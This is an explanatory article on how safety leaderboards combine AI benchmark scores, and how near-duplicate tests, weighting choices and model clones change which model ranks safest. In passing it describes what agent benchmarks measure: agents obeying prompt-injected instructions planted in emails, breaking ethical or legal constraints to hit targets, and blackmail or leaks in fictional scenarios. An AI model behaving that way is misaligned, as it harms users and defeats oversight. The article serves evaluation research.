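# How near-duplicate tests can change which AI model ranks safest

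## How many safety tests become one ranking

A safety leaderboard ranks AI models from safest to least safe. Its makers run a set of tests on every model, record how often each model behaves badly, and combine the results into one ranking. A high rank can be worth money. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that leaderboard rank is correlated with commercial adoption.

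Combining test results can distort a ranking when several tests measure nearly the same thing, because that thing then counts several times. Whoever picks the tests can therefore affect which model ranks first. The size of the effect depends on the method for turning results into a ranking, which varies between leaderboards.

A *test* is one scored evaluation that enters the ranking as a unit, either a whole benchmark or a part of one with its own score. The *test suite* is the set of tests that a leaderboard combines. A model's *unsafe rate* on a test is the share of cases in which the model behaves unsafely, so lower is safer.

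### The score matrix

A *score matrix* is a table of test results with one row per model and one column per test. A *ranking rule* takes a score matrix and returns one ordering of the models. In the formulas below, u(A, t) is the unsafe rate of model A on test t, n is the number of models, and m is the number of tests.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four tests for agents, which are models that can act by using software tools. The matrix below is part of a larger one in their paper, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*.

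| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | .04 | .50 | .00 | .36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | .06 | .55 | .00 | .33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .06 | 1.00 | .00 | .12 |
| GPT-5.4 | .04 | 1.00 | .00 | .24 |
| Grok 4.20 | .74 | .40 | .02 | .67 |

AgentHarm measures how often an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks at a user's request. AgentDojo measures how often prompt injection works, meaning that an agent follows instructions an attacker has planted in material it handles, such as an email. InjecAgent also measures prompt injection, with attacks that aim to cause direct harm or steal data. ODCV-Bench measures how often an agent breaks ethical, legal or safety constraints to meet a performance target.

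Any ranking of the five models below illustrates how a rule works and is not a verdict on the models. The AgentHarm column is based on only 50 tasks per model, so .04 means two unsafe results and .06 means three. The 95% confidence intervals are .01 to .13 for a score of .04 and .02 to .16 for .06, so the order of the four low-scoring models on that test is quite uncertain. GPT-5.4 also judged the AgentHarm results, including its own. Newer models have superseded all five. Li and colleagues chose not to combine their four columns into a leaderboard because the tests measure different things in different ways.

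### Five ranking rules

Much of the theory of ranking rules comes from the study of elections. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats models as candidates and tests as voters. Each test's ordering of the models is its vote, and the ranking rule is the electoral system. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) takes the same view and notes that a vote can be just a ranking or a set of pairwise comparisons, without scores.

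**Mean.** The simplest rule averages each model's row and puts the lowest average first.

mean(A) = [u(A, 1) + u(A, 2) + … + u(A, m)] / m

It is the default in many well-known capability benchmarks. On the matrix above, it gives these scores, from first place to last: Qwen 3.5 Plus .225, GPT-OSS-20B .235, Claude Opus 4.6 .295, GPT-5.4 .32 and Grok 4.20 .4575. The formula weights the four columns equally, but columns with a wider spread of scores affect the ranking more. InjecAgent scores run only from .00 to .02 and hardly separate the models, while AgentDojo scores run from .40 to 1.00 and account for most of the gap between Qwen 3.5 Plus and both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

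The **mean win rate** is the share of rival models that a model beats on each test, averaged across tests. The model with the highest average ranks first.

win(A, t) = [rivals with a higher unsafe rate on t + ½ × rivals with the same rate] / (n − 1)

mean win rate(A) = [win(A, 1) + … + win(A, m)] / m

On AgentDojo, Qwen 3.5 Plus has a lower unsafe rate than three of the other four models, so its win rate is .75. Its average win rate over all four tests is .625, ahead of GPT-5.4 (.594), Claude Opus 4.6 (.531), GPT-OSS-20B (.50) and Grok 4.20 (.25). GPT-5.4 thus moves from fourth place to second.

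The mean win rate is nearly the same as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. On each test, the best of n models gets n − 1 points, the next gets n − 2, and so on down to zero, and the model with the highest total wins. When no test has ties, the two methods produce identical rankings. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, includes a short proof that also covers ties. If a tie counts as half a win and tied models share the average of the places they occupy, the mean win rate equals 1 − (average place − 1)/(n − 1). Qwen 3.5 Plus has an average place of 2.5, which gives a mean win rate of .625.

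Other papers treat ties differently. Zhang and Hardt's formula counts only outright wins, while Gordienko and colleagues count a tie as a full win. The choice affects this ranking because four of the five models tie at .00 on InjecAgent. If ties count as full wins, GPT-5.4 shares first place with Qwen 3.5 Plus.

**Median.** This rule sorts each model's unsafe rates and takes the middle one.

median(A) = the middle value of u(A, 1), …, u(A, m) in order of size

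With an even number of tests, the median is usually the midpoint of the two middle values. Claude Opus 4.6 has .00, .06, .12 and 1.00, so its median is .09, the lowest of the five. Its median would be the same if its rate on AgentDojo were .13 instead of 1.00. This insensitivity to extreme values makes the median attractive in statistics, but it is less clearly an advantage in a safety ranking, where the extreme value may be the one that matters. Gordienko and colleagues instead use the better of the two middle scores, which puts Qwen 3.5 Plus and GPT-5.4 in joint first place at .04.

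**Pairwise majority.** Two models meet head to head, and the one that is safer on more tests wins.

A beats B if (number of tests with u(A, t) < u(B, t)) > (number of tests with u(B, t) < u(A, t))

Qwen 3.5 Plus beats GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Opus 4.6 by two tests to one and Grok 4.20 by three to one. It draws with GPT-5.4 at one test each. GPT-5.4 is also unbeaten, so the rule doesn't produce a single winner. The draws also don't form a consistent ranking, because Qwen 3.5 Plus draws with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 draws with Claude Opus 4.6, but Qwen 3.5 Plus beats Claude Opus 4.6.

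Pairwise majority can even produce a cycle instead of a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models on formal logic questions, treating accuracy, speed and answer length as one voter each. By majority, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. The paper found such cycles in 51 of the 57 exam subjects it checked. A leaderboard that uses pairwise majority therefore needs another rule to break cycles.

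**Worst case.** A model's highest unsafe rate decides its place, and the lowest of these maxima comes first.

worst(A) = the largest of u(A, 1), …, u(A, m)

The reason for this rule is that an attacker will look for a model's weak spot, and good results on other tests won't help then. Qwen 3.5 Plus again ranks first with .50, followed by GPT-OSS-20B with .55. Grok 4.20, last under every other rule, is third with .74 because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both have 1.00 on AgentDojo.

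The table shows the values for the four rules that give each model a number. Higher is better for the mean win rate, and lower is better for the other three.

| Model | Mean | Mean win rate | Median | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | .225 | .625 | .20 | .50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | .235 | .50 | .195 | .55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .295 | .531 | .09 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | .32 | .594 | .14 | 1.00 |
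| Grok 4.20 | .4575 | .25 | .535 | .74 |

### Scores or only order

The mean, the median and the worst case use the scores themselves. Mean win rate and pairwise majority use only the order of the models on each test. Zhang and Hardt call the first kind of rule *cardinal* and the second *ordinal*.

Suppose Grok 4.20's rate on AgentHarm were .10 instead of .74. It would still be the highest in its column, so the ranking under any ordinal rule would stay the same. But its mean would drop from .4575 to .2975, and Grok 4.20 would overtake GPT-5.4 in a ranking by mean.

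Cardinal rules need scores that are comparable across tests. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which proposes ranking models by voting methods, identifies a weakness of the mean: it assumes that all the metrics are of one kind. The four columns of the example are all proportions between 0 and 1, but the proportion of harmful requests that an agent fulfils and the proportion of attacks that succeed against it are not obviously comparable quantities. An ordinal rule avoids this problem by using only the order of the models on each test, so it ignores the size of the gaps between them. On ODCV-Bench, the step from GPT-OSS-20B (.33) to Qwen 3.5 Plus (.36) counts for as much as the step from Qwen 3.5 Plus to Grok 4.20 (.67).

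Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a framework for testing language models, at first ranked models by mean win rate. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) defended this choice because a win rate keeps its meaning when tests have different scales or units, but they conceded that it can't be interpreted alone because it depends on which other models are in the table. A later HELM leaderboard switched to mean scores in 2025. Its developers cited that dependence and the sensitivity of win rates to small differences in score, as Gordienko and colleagues recount in their paper on rigging benchmarks.

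No ordinal rule avoids every such problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting system can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions, and Zhang and Hardt extend the theorem to benchmarks. With at least three tests and three models, no ordinal rule can meet all four conditions: it works for every possible pattern of results, it ranks A above B whenever all tests do, no single test always determines the ranking, and the order of A and B doesn't depend on which other models are present. Mean win rate fails the last condition. Pairwise majority meets it because it compares only the two models in question, but it can produce cycles, so it doesn't always give a ranking.

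### Why equal weight is a choice

The voting analogy fails in one important way. Each citizen in an election has a claim to a vote of equal value, but a benchmark's designer has no prior obligation to treat all tests alike and may give them different weights, as Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) point out in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*.

A *test weight* is a number that fixes how much a test counts. With weights w(1), …, w(m) that add up to 1, the mean becomes

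weighted mean(A) = w(1) × u(A, 1) + w(2) × u(A, 2) + … + w(m) × u(A, m)

The plain mean is the special case where every weight is 1/m. The mean win rate can be weighted in the same way, and in a pairwise majority a test with twice the weight counts as two votes.

The makers of a leaderboard choose weights when they report a plain average, whether or not they think of it as a choice. The staff of one leaderboard explained their choice in *Average Column*, a discussion thread about the Open LLM Leaderboard on the Hugging Face website. DaytonaPhil had called the leaderboard's average statistically invalid and asked for its removal. The staff kept the column, replying that the datasets did differ in size, but that they wanted to average over "capabilities" and regarded each task as one block.

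Counting every case equally, the alternative they rejected, would make a large difference in the five-model example. Li and colleagues ran 50 cases per model on AgentHarm, 250 on AgentDojo, 50 on InjecAgent and about 80 on ODCV-Bench. Weighting by those counts gives AgentDojo .58 of the total, compared with .25 in the plain mean. The weighted means are about .36 for Qwen 3.5 Plus, .39 for GPT-OSS-20B, .45 for Grok 4.20, .61 for Claude Opus 4.6 and .63 for GPT-5.4. The change in weighting alone moves Grok 4.20 from last place to third.

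Neither set of weights is neutral. The number of cases in a test often reflects how easy they were to write, which is a poor guide to the test's importance. Equal weights per test assume something about how the tests relate to one another. Berriaud and Wattenhofer observe that equal weights would be appropriate if the tests all differed from each other to the same degree, were all alike, or had some other symmetry. A suite with three tests of prompt injection and one for each of the other risks meets none of these conditions.

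The equal-weight mean also doesn't specify what counts as one test. AgentDojo consists of five simulated workspaces, which Li and colleagues average into a single column. A leaderboard could instead list them as five columns. Each column would still have the same weight, but prompt injection would count for more. The simplest way to see how such a change affects the ranking is to enter one column twice, which needs no new data.

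## What makes two tests near-duplicates

Entering a column twice adds an exact copy of a test. A real suite is more likely to contain two tests that are alike in some respects and different in others. They can overlap in four ways:

- They use the same prompts, or paraphrases of them.
- Their makers say that they measure the same risk.
- They rank the models in the same order.
- They give each model nearly the same score.

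One kind of overlap doesn't guarantee another. In the five-model matrix above, AgentDojo and InjecAgent both measure prompt injection, but Grok 4.20 has the lowest unsafe rate on AgentDojo and the highest on InjecAgent. (The InjecAgent score of .02 reflects a single failure in 50 cases.)

A *near-duplicate test* gives almost the same results as another test for the models being compared. The definition covers only results because a ranking rule uses only the score matrix. The tests' prompts and stated risks matter for the separate question of how much weight each test deserves.

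### Repeated prompts

A single test can contain near-duplicate prompts. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of prompts within each of two widely used collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. They counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a chosen threshold. At a threshold of .95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were duplicated. At .99, where the prompts are almost exact copies, over 11% were.

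No similarity threshold is standard, so Golchin and Wetter compared the safety datasets with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of .85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a GSM8K sample of the same size. HarmBench had far less repetition, with 16% of prompts duplicated at that threshold, compared with 3.5% in its GSM8K sample. The .85 figures may partly reflect stock phrases that recur in the safety datasets, such as "step-by-step instructions", but these phrases are less likely to explain the figures at .95 and .99.

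Repeated prompts give one request extra weight within a test, so a model that refuses it gets credit several times. The same request can also enter a suite through several tests, because later datasets, including StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench, contain material drawn from AdvBench and HarmBench.

Some researchers remove repeats when they merge datasets. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of reasoning models, combines prompts from seven public sources and removes repeats and lightly edited attacks because they could give some sources too much weight. It measures overlap by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words or word pieces that two prompts share, divided by the number that appear in either. This method catches small edits but can miss a paraphrase in new words.

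Two tests with identical prompts can produce very different scores if their scorers differ. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated five safety benchmarks into prompts and scorers, then ran every combination on 13 open models. A scorer is the judge model with its instructions and threshold. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer gave an average unsafe rate of .974, while the other four scorers gave the same answers rates of about .45, .35, .29 and .12. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, whereas the JailbreakBench scorer, which gave the lowest rate, requires specific harmful details.

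*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) makes the opposite comparison, modernising the prompts of an earlier safety benchmark while keeping the same judge. It tested 14 models on both versions, and the average safety score was .06 lower on the new prompts, on a scale where 1 is safest. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by .20, while Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 improved slightly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both versions, so the versions would be exact duplicates in a comparison of only those two models.

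### The same risk, a different ranking

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight benchmarks of cybersecurity skill on ten models. Two of these, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, each include a test in which models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and another in which they name the group behind an attack. One might expect the two tests of each task to rank the models similarly.

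The audit measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which compares how many pairs of models two tests put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. It equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and it corrects for ties. Tau-b was .29 for the vulnerability tests and .24 for the attribution tests. Ten models form 45 pairs, so without ties, .29 means that about 29 pairs have the same order on both tests and 16 have opposite orders. With so few models, values this low may not differ reliably from zero.

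Berriche and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to scoring conventions. In the attribution task, CTI-Bench can give credit for naming a related group, while AthenaBench marks each answer as either right or wrong. In the vulnerability task, CTI-Bench reports an average error, where lower is better, while AthenaBench converts the error into a percentage, where higher is better. Combining the two scores without reversing one would reward good models on one test and penalise them on the other.

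Safety benchmarks show a similar problem, but its size depends on the harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched harm categories across benchmarks by their labels and used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests rank the models. The average correlation between benchmarks was .84 for fraud but only .29 for privacy. Within a single benchmark, privacy scores had an average correlation of .69 with scores for other harms. Tests of different harms in the same benchmark could therefore rank models more similarly than tests of the same named harm in different benchmarks. The same label may cover different content, since one benchmark's privacy prompts need not resemble another's.

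Tests with different subjects can also be near-duplicates. MMLU-Pro is a knowledge test that covers 14 subjects, from biology to economics. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found an average rank correlation of .95 between MMLU-Pro's subjects, and .99 between mathematics and physics. A leaderboard that listed the subjects as 14 separate tests would look broad but produce nearly the same ranking for each one.

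Tests with similar questions are more likely to rank models similarly. Across all 253 pairs of tasks in the cybersecurity audit, the correlation between how similar two tasks' content was and how similarly they ranked models was .516. This is too weak for comparing question text to replace comparing results.

### Effective dimensionality

A rank correlation compares two tests at a time. *Effective dimensionality* estimates how many independent signals a whole suite of tests carries. Sha and Zhao borrowed the formula from physics and neuroscience.

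The calculation starts by subtracting each test's mean from its column of the score matrix, which leaves only the differences between models. The next step splits this variation into patterns that are uncorrelated with one another. A pattern might, for example, separate models A and B from models C and D. Each pattern has a singular value, s, and s² is the amount of variation that the pattern accounts for. The final step combines them:

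effective dimensionality = (s₁² + s₂² + …)² / (s₁⁴ + s₂⁴ + …)

The result is 1 if one pattern accounts for all the variation and 3 if three patterns account for it equally. It can't exceed the number of tests or the number of models.

Take four invented models and three tests, where Test 2 is a copy of Test 1:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .10 | .10 | .10 |
| B | .10 | .10 | .30 |
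| C | .30 | .30 | .10 |
| D | .30 | .30 | .30 |

Every column has a mean of .20, so subtracting the mean turns each entry into −.10 or +.10. The squares in each column add up to .04. Tests 1 and 2 have the same pattern, so together they account for .08. Test 3's pattern is uncorrelated with theirs and accounts for the other .04. The squared singular values are therefore .08, .04 and 0.

effective dimensionality = (.08 + .04)² / (.08² + .04²) = .0144 / .0080 = 1.8

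Without the copy, the effective dimensionality would be exactly 2. A second copy of Test 1 would lower it to 1.6, and further copies would bring it closer to 1. The suite contains two distinct signals in every case, but effective dimensionality falls as the copies make one of them dominate, so it isn't a literal count.

The number also depends on how widely each test's scores are spread. If Test 3 ran only from .19 to .21, Tests 1 and 3 alone would give 1.02, although neither predicts the other. Rescaling every column to the same spread before the calculation avoids this. Sha and Zhao also found that the number is too high on pass/fail data. In simulations, it was 1.5 to 8 times the true number of signals, although it ranked the simulated suites almost correctly. They therefore treat it as an upper bound and a way to screen for redundancy.

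The result also depends on which means the analyst subtracts. For BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Sha and Zhao get 28.9 after subtracting each task's mean, but 4.4 after subtracting each model's mean. The same choice may have affected another result from the cybersecurity audit. Berriche and colleagues found that one pattern explained 95.25% of the variation in scores across 23 tasks, and concluded that most of the tasks capture the same broad performance. But they say they standardised the columns of a matrix of 23 tasks by ten models, and those columns appear to be the models. If so, differences in difficulty between tasks stayed in the data, and the dominant pattern could mostly reflect all ten models scoring lower on the same tasks. That would not be evidence that the tasks rank the models alike.

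### Six scores that carry about 1.7 signals

Sha and Zhao's main example is the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by capability rather than safety. It averages six scores: IFEval for following instructions, BBH and MuSR for reasoning, MATH for mathematics, GPQA for graduate-level science and MMLU-Pro for knowledge. Across 4,576 models, the six scores had an effective dimensionality of 1.66. In seven subgroups, such as models of one family or size, it ranged from 1.49 to 2.20.

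BBH and MMLU-Pro were the clearest near-duplicates, with a rank correlation of .96 overall and at least .88 in every subgroup. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than .02, while removing IFEval, the test least correlated with the rest, changed it by .30.

Dropping MMLU-Pro still moved the leader to fourth and put a version of Qwen2.5-72B in first place. The two rankings were otherwise close, with a Kendall's tau of .946 and nine of the top ten models in common, although 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Dropping IFEval changed the ranking more, with a tau of about .83. This is expected because removing a near-duplicate takes away less information than removing a distinct test, but a small change is enough to reorder models that are close together at the top.

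Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six tests. A different model came first in 38% of the draws, and 23 models reached first place at least once. When they kept the weights close to equal, the leader changed in 12% of draws. The model that led under equal weights was only 441st on MATH. These results show that first place depends heavily on the weights, but they don't show how much of this is due to near-duplicates. The winner could also change with the weights if the six tests were unrelated, because a model that is good at one might be poor at another.

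### Correlations change with the models

The correlation between two tests can even change sign when the set of models changes. MATH and MuSR had a rank correlation of about +.5 across the full Open LLM Leaderboard, but −.64 in a subset of 188 mostly well-known models. Larger models tend to do better on both tests, which raises the correlation in samples that include many sizes. Size doesn't explain everything, because the correlation in the subset was still about −.63 after Sha and Zhao adjusted for size. They suggest that the selection of models or differences in training also played a part.

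A negative correlation between two tests limits how well an average can reflect both. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised tests have a correlation of r, no weighted average of them with positive weights can correlate above √((1 + r)/2) with both. This ceiling is .42 when r = −.64 and .99 when r = .96, so averaging near-duplicates loses almost no information about either.

Safety tests often have small samples, which are especially unreliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared AgentHarm with R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work. With seven models, the correlation between safety on AgentHarm and recognising harmless records on R-Judge was −.64, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models it was +.02. The researchers then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the groups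 had a correlation of at least .5 in either direction.

A single model can create a high correlation between two tests. In the five-model matrix, the Pearson correlation between AgentHarm and InjecAgent is above .99, although the tests cover different risks. The whole correlation comes from Grok 4.20, which has the highest unsafe rate on both. The other four models all score .00 on InjecAgent, so the correlation is undefined without Grok 4.20.

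Tests may also overlap to a different degree on the best models than on ordinary ones. Sha and Zhao sorted the Open LLM Leaderboard by average score and calculated effective dimensionality for successive groups of 500 models. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. A leaderboard that compares only the newest frontier models would need to measure overlap on those models, which provide few data points.

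### When ability explains the agreement

Two tests may agree only because more capable models do better on both. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this by correlating 26 chat models' results on safety tests with a capability score for each model. They calculated the score from 12 capability benchmarks, using the pattern that accounted for the most variation in the models' results.

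Several safety tests correlated with general capability as strongly as capability benchmarks correlated with each other, which was .68 on average. The correlation was .82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and .81 for TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. Developers could present a gain in general ability as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing. On other tests, more capable models scored worse. They were more sycophantic, for example, and the correlation between capability and safety on that measure was −.67.

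Whether two tests are near-duplicates could depend on the choice of metric. Ren and colleagues used two metrics on the same questions to measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of .96 with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only .20.

More recent results don't support a general claim that safety tests measure capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether agents tend towards dangerous behaviour, reports a correlation of about .10 between safety and a rating of general ability based on users' votes. Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) was +.08 among 21 models and +.34 in a larger set of 41. The correlation between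 capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −.44 among 21 models and −.16 among 40. These are tests of behaviour, so they don't contradict the 2024 result for tests of moral knowledge.

Researchers can adjust for capability by removing the part of each test's ranking that capability predicts and correlating what remains. After this adjustment, AgentHarm and a jailbreak test built on StrongREJECT still had a correlation of .72 across 19 models. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, and the adjusted correlation is better evidence that they share a signal than a raw correlation would be. The estimate is still imprecise. Its 95% interval ran from .17 to .97, and could include zero depending on how two models with missing AgentHarm results would have scored.

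### Overlap that affects rankings and overlap that affects weights

If two tests put the models in the same order, a ranking rule counts that order twice, whether the tests agree because of copied prompts, general ability or chance.

Whether two tests are duplicates depends, however, on the rule used to rank the models. For an ordinal rule, such as mean win rate or pairwise majority, two tests are duplicates if they put the models in the same order. For the mean, the size of the gaps between models also counts. A test on which every model's unsafe rate is .20 higher than on another has the same effect on the ranking, while a test with the same order but gaps half as large has half the effect. For the median and the worst case, even a constant difference of .20 can change the ranking.

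Two tests can therefore be near-duplicates under one rule but not another. For example, a repeat of AgentHarm could easily swap the .04 and .06 scores in the five-model matrix. This would hardly change the means but could change the mean win rates considerably.

Two highly correlated tests may still deserve separate weights, because correlations describe only the models tested so far. Sha and Zhao note that such tests may measure one ability, or separate abilities that happen to go together in current models. For example, a future model might refuse every harmful request from its user, which AgentHarm tests, but obey instructions planted in an email, which InjecAgent tests. A suite that had dropped InjecAgent as redundant would miss that failure.

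Two tests can measure the same risk even when their results disagree. If two scorers rate the same answers to the same prompts differently, they differ in how they measure one risk. Giving each scorer's version of the test full weight would count that risk twice, even if the two rankings had little in common.

The risk a test measures is thus a better basis for its weight than its correlation with other tests. The privacy results show that labels alone aren't enough to establish that risk, so someone has to examine the prompts and the scoring. Correlation is useful for deciding which tests to examine. Sha and Zhao suggest flagging pairs of tests that correlate above .9 and checking that a new test correlates below .7 with every existing one. Any method that calculates weights from similarity has to choose between similarity of content and of results, and the two can give very different weights.

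## Copies of models and copies of tests: what independence of clones covers

Voting theorists have studied duplicates for decades, but mostly duplicate candidates. If models are candidates and tests are voters, the best-known axiom on duplicates, *independence of clones*, covers copied models but not copied tests.

### Tideman's axiom

*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) begins with a school election. At twelve, Tideman ran for class treasurer against Michelle and also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. Tideman got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. The two friends split votes that might have elected either of them if she had run alone against Tideman.

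Two or more candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them or level with any of them. On a leaderboard, model B′ is a clone of model B if every test places the two next to each other, with no other model between or tied with them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone from a set of them never changes the answer to either of these questions:

- Does some member of the set win?
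- Does a particular candidate outside the set win?

The axiom lets victory pass from one clone to another. It covers only the winner, so the order of the lower places may change.

### How a clone changes the mean win rate

In Tideman's school election, the extra candidate hurt the candidate she resembled, but under the Borda count an extra candidate can help the one it resembles. Suppose three tests rank model A above model B, and two rank B above A. A gets 3 points and B gets 2, so A wins. B's developer then adds B′, which ranks just below B on every test.

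| Tests | Order | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, B′ | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | B, B′, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins, although the order of A and B has not changed on any test. B gains a point from B′ on all five tests, but A gains one only on the three tests where it beats B. The mean win rate has the same flaw, since A stays at .60 while B rises from .40 to .70.

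More generally, suppose A beats B on k of m tests and B's developer adds c such clones. A then has k(1 + c) points and B has (m − k) + cm, so B leads when

c > (2k − m) / (m − k)

If A wins four of the five tests, B needs four clones. If A wins all five, no number of clones is enough.

When a tie counts as half a win, a slightly worse copy helps B more than a perfect one. If B′ ties with B on every test, A has 6 points and B and B′ have 4.5 each, so A stays first. If a tie counts as a full win instead, B and B′ have 7 points each and both beat A.

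The five-model matrix from the start shows the same effect with real scores. Qwen 3.5 Plus led GPT-5.4 on mean win rate by .625 to .594. Suppose the table also contained two invented variants of GPT-5.4, each with one more unsafe result than the original on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, but not on AgentDojo, where GPT-5.4 already has the worst possible score. The variants aren't strict clones because they tie with other models on some tests. Adding them would still raise GPT-5.4 to .688 and Qwen 3.5 Plus only to .667, putting GPT-5.4 first.

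The plain mean, the median and the worst case don't have this problem, because each uses only a model's own row of the score matrix. This holds only if the scores are fixed, so a leaderboard that rescales each test by the best and worst models present can still have the problem.

### Voting rules that resist model clones

Only two of the 13 existing voting rules Tideman examined were fully independent of clones. One was instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. The other declared a tie whenever the leading candidates formed a cycle. Tideman therefore proposed a new rule, *ranked pairs*.

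Ranked pairs and two later favourites among researchers, the *Schulze method* and *maximal lotteries*, all start from the margin between each pair of models:

margin(A, B) = (number of tests on which A is safer) − (number of tests on which B is safer)

Ranked pairs sorts the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest. It accepts each result in turn, but skips any that would create a cycle with those it has already accepted.

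The Schulze method also counts indirect wins. If A beats B and B beats C, there is a path from A to C, and its strength is the smaller of the two margins. A ranks above C if the strongest path from A to C is stronger than the strongest path from C to A.

A maximal lottery gives each model a probability instead of a rank, so that a model drawn with these probabilities has an average margin of at least zero against any rival. Lanctot and colleagues turn this into a ranking by removing the models with positive probability and repeating the calculation on the rest.

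Their paper compares these rules with older ones on three properties. Under *Condorcet consistency*, a model that beats every other model head to head always wins. *Population consistency*, explained at the end of this section, concerns merging two sets of tests.

| Rule | Condorcet consistency | Independence of clones | Population consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | No | Yes |
| Approval | No | No | Yes |
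| Borda | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No |
| Kemeny-Young | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Schulze | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tideman proved that instant-runoff voting, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote, is independent of clones. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (2024) also counts it among the few standard rules that are. Lanctot and colleagues list the single transferable vote too, but don't credit it with this property.

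Ranked pairs is completely independent of clones only with a special way of breaking ties, as Zavist and Tideman (1989) showed in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*. *Split Cycle* (2020), which proposes another clone-proof rule, notes that ranked pairs with this tie-breaking no longer treats all voters alike. Tied margins are rare in an election with thousands of voters, but they will often occur on a leaderboard with four or five tests.

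Real variants of a model are also rarely exact clones. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters that must be ignored for them to be exact clones. With four or more candidates, instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and Schulze can all fail independence for such near-clones, however small that share is. In the counterexample for ranked pairs, all but 13 voters rank candidates a and b next to each other, and the total number of voters can be arbitrarily large. Candidate a wins when both run, but if either is removed, a candidate outside the pair wins.

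Such failures need unusual patterns of votes. If one candidate beats all the others head to head, the winner under ranked pairs and Schulze stays the same when a losing near-clone withdraws. Delemazure also studied votes from Scottish elections, figure skating competitions and deliberation experiments. The closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the result. Exact clones appeared in 22 of the 48 skating competitions, which had seven to nine judges, but in none of the 1,070 Scottish elections. A leaderboard with only a handful of tests acting as voters is more like the skating competitions.

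### Why these rules don't resist copied tests

Adding a clone of a model leaves the margins between the other models unchanged, but adding a copy of a test can change all of them. In the five-test example, A beats B by three tests to two. If two copies of a test that favours B are added, B beats A by four to three, and ranked pairs, Schulze and maximal lotteries all switch to B.

The effect can be larger when the margins form a cycle. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tests. Four rank the models A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. The table shows the effect of adding two copies of a test that ranks them B, C, A.

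| Suite | Margin of A over B | Margin of B over C | Margin of C over A | Order under ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tests | 3 | 5 | 1 | A, B, C |
| With two copies | 1 | 7 | 3 | B, C, A |

With nine tests, ranked pairs accepts B over C and then A over B, and skips C over A. When the copies are added, C over A has a larger margin than A over B, so ranked pairs accepts C over A and skips A over B, and A falls from first place to last. The Schulze method gives the same two rankings.

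The maximal lottery also changes, but differently. A's probability rises from .56 to .64, B's rises from .11 to .27, and C's falls from .33 to .09. A gains probability even though both added tests rank it last, because each model's probability depends on the margin between the other two, and B's margin over C has grown.

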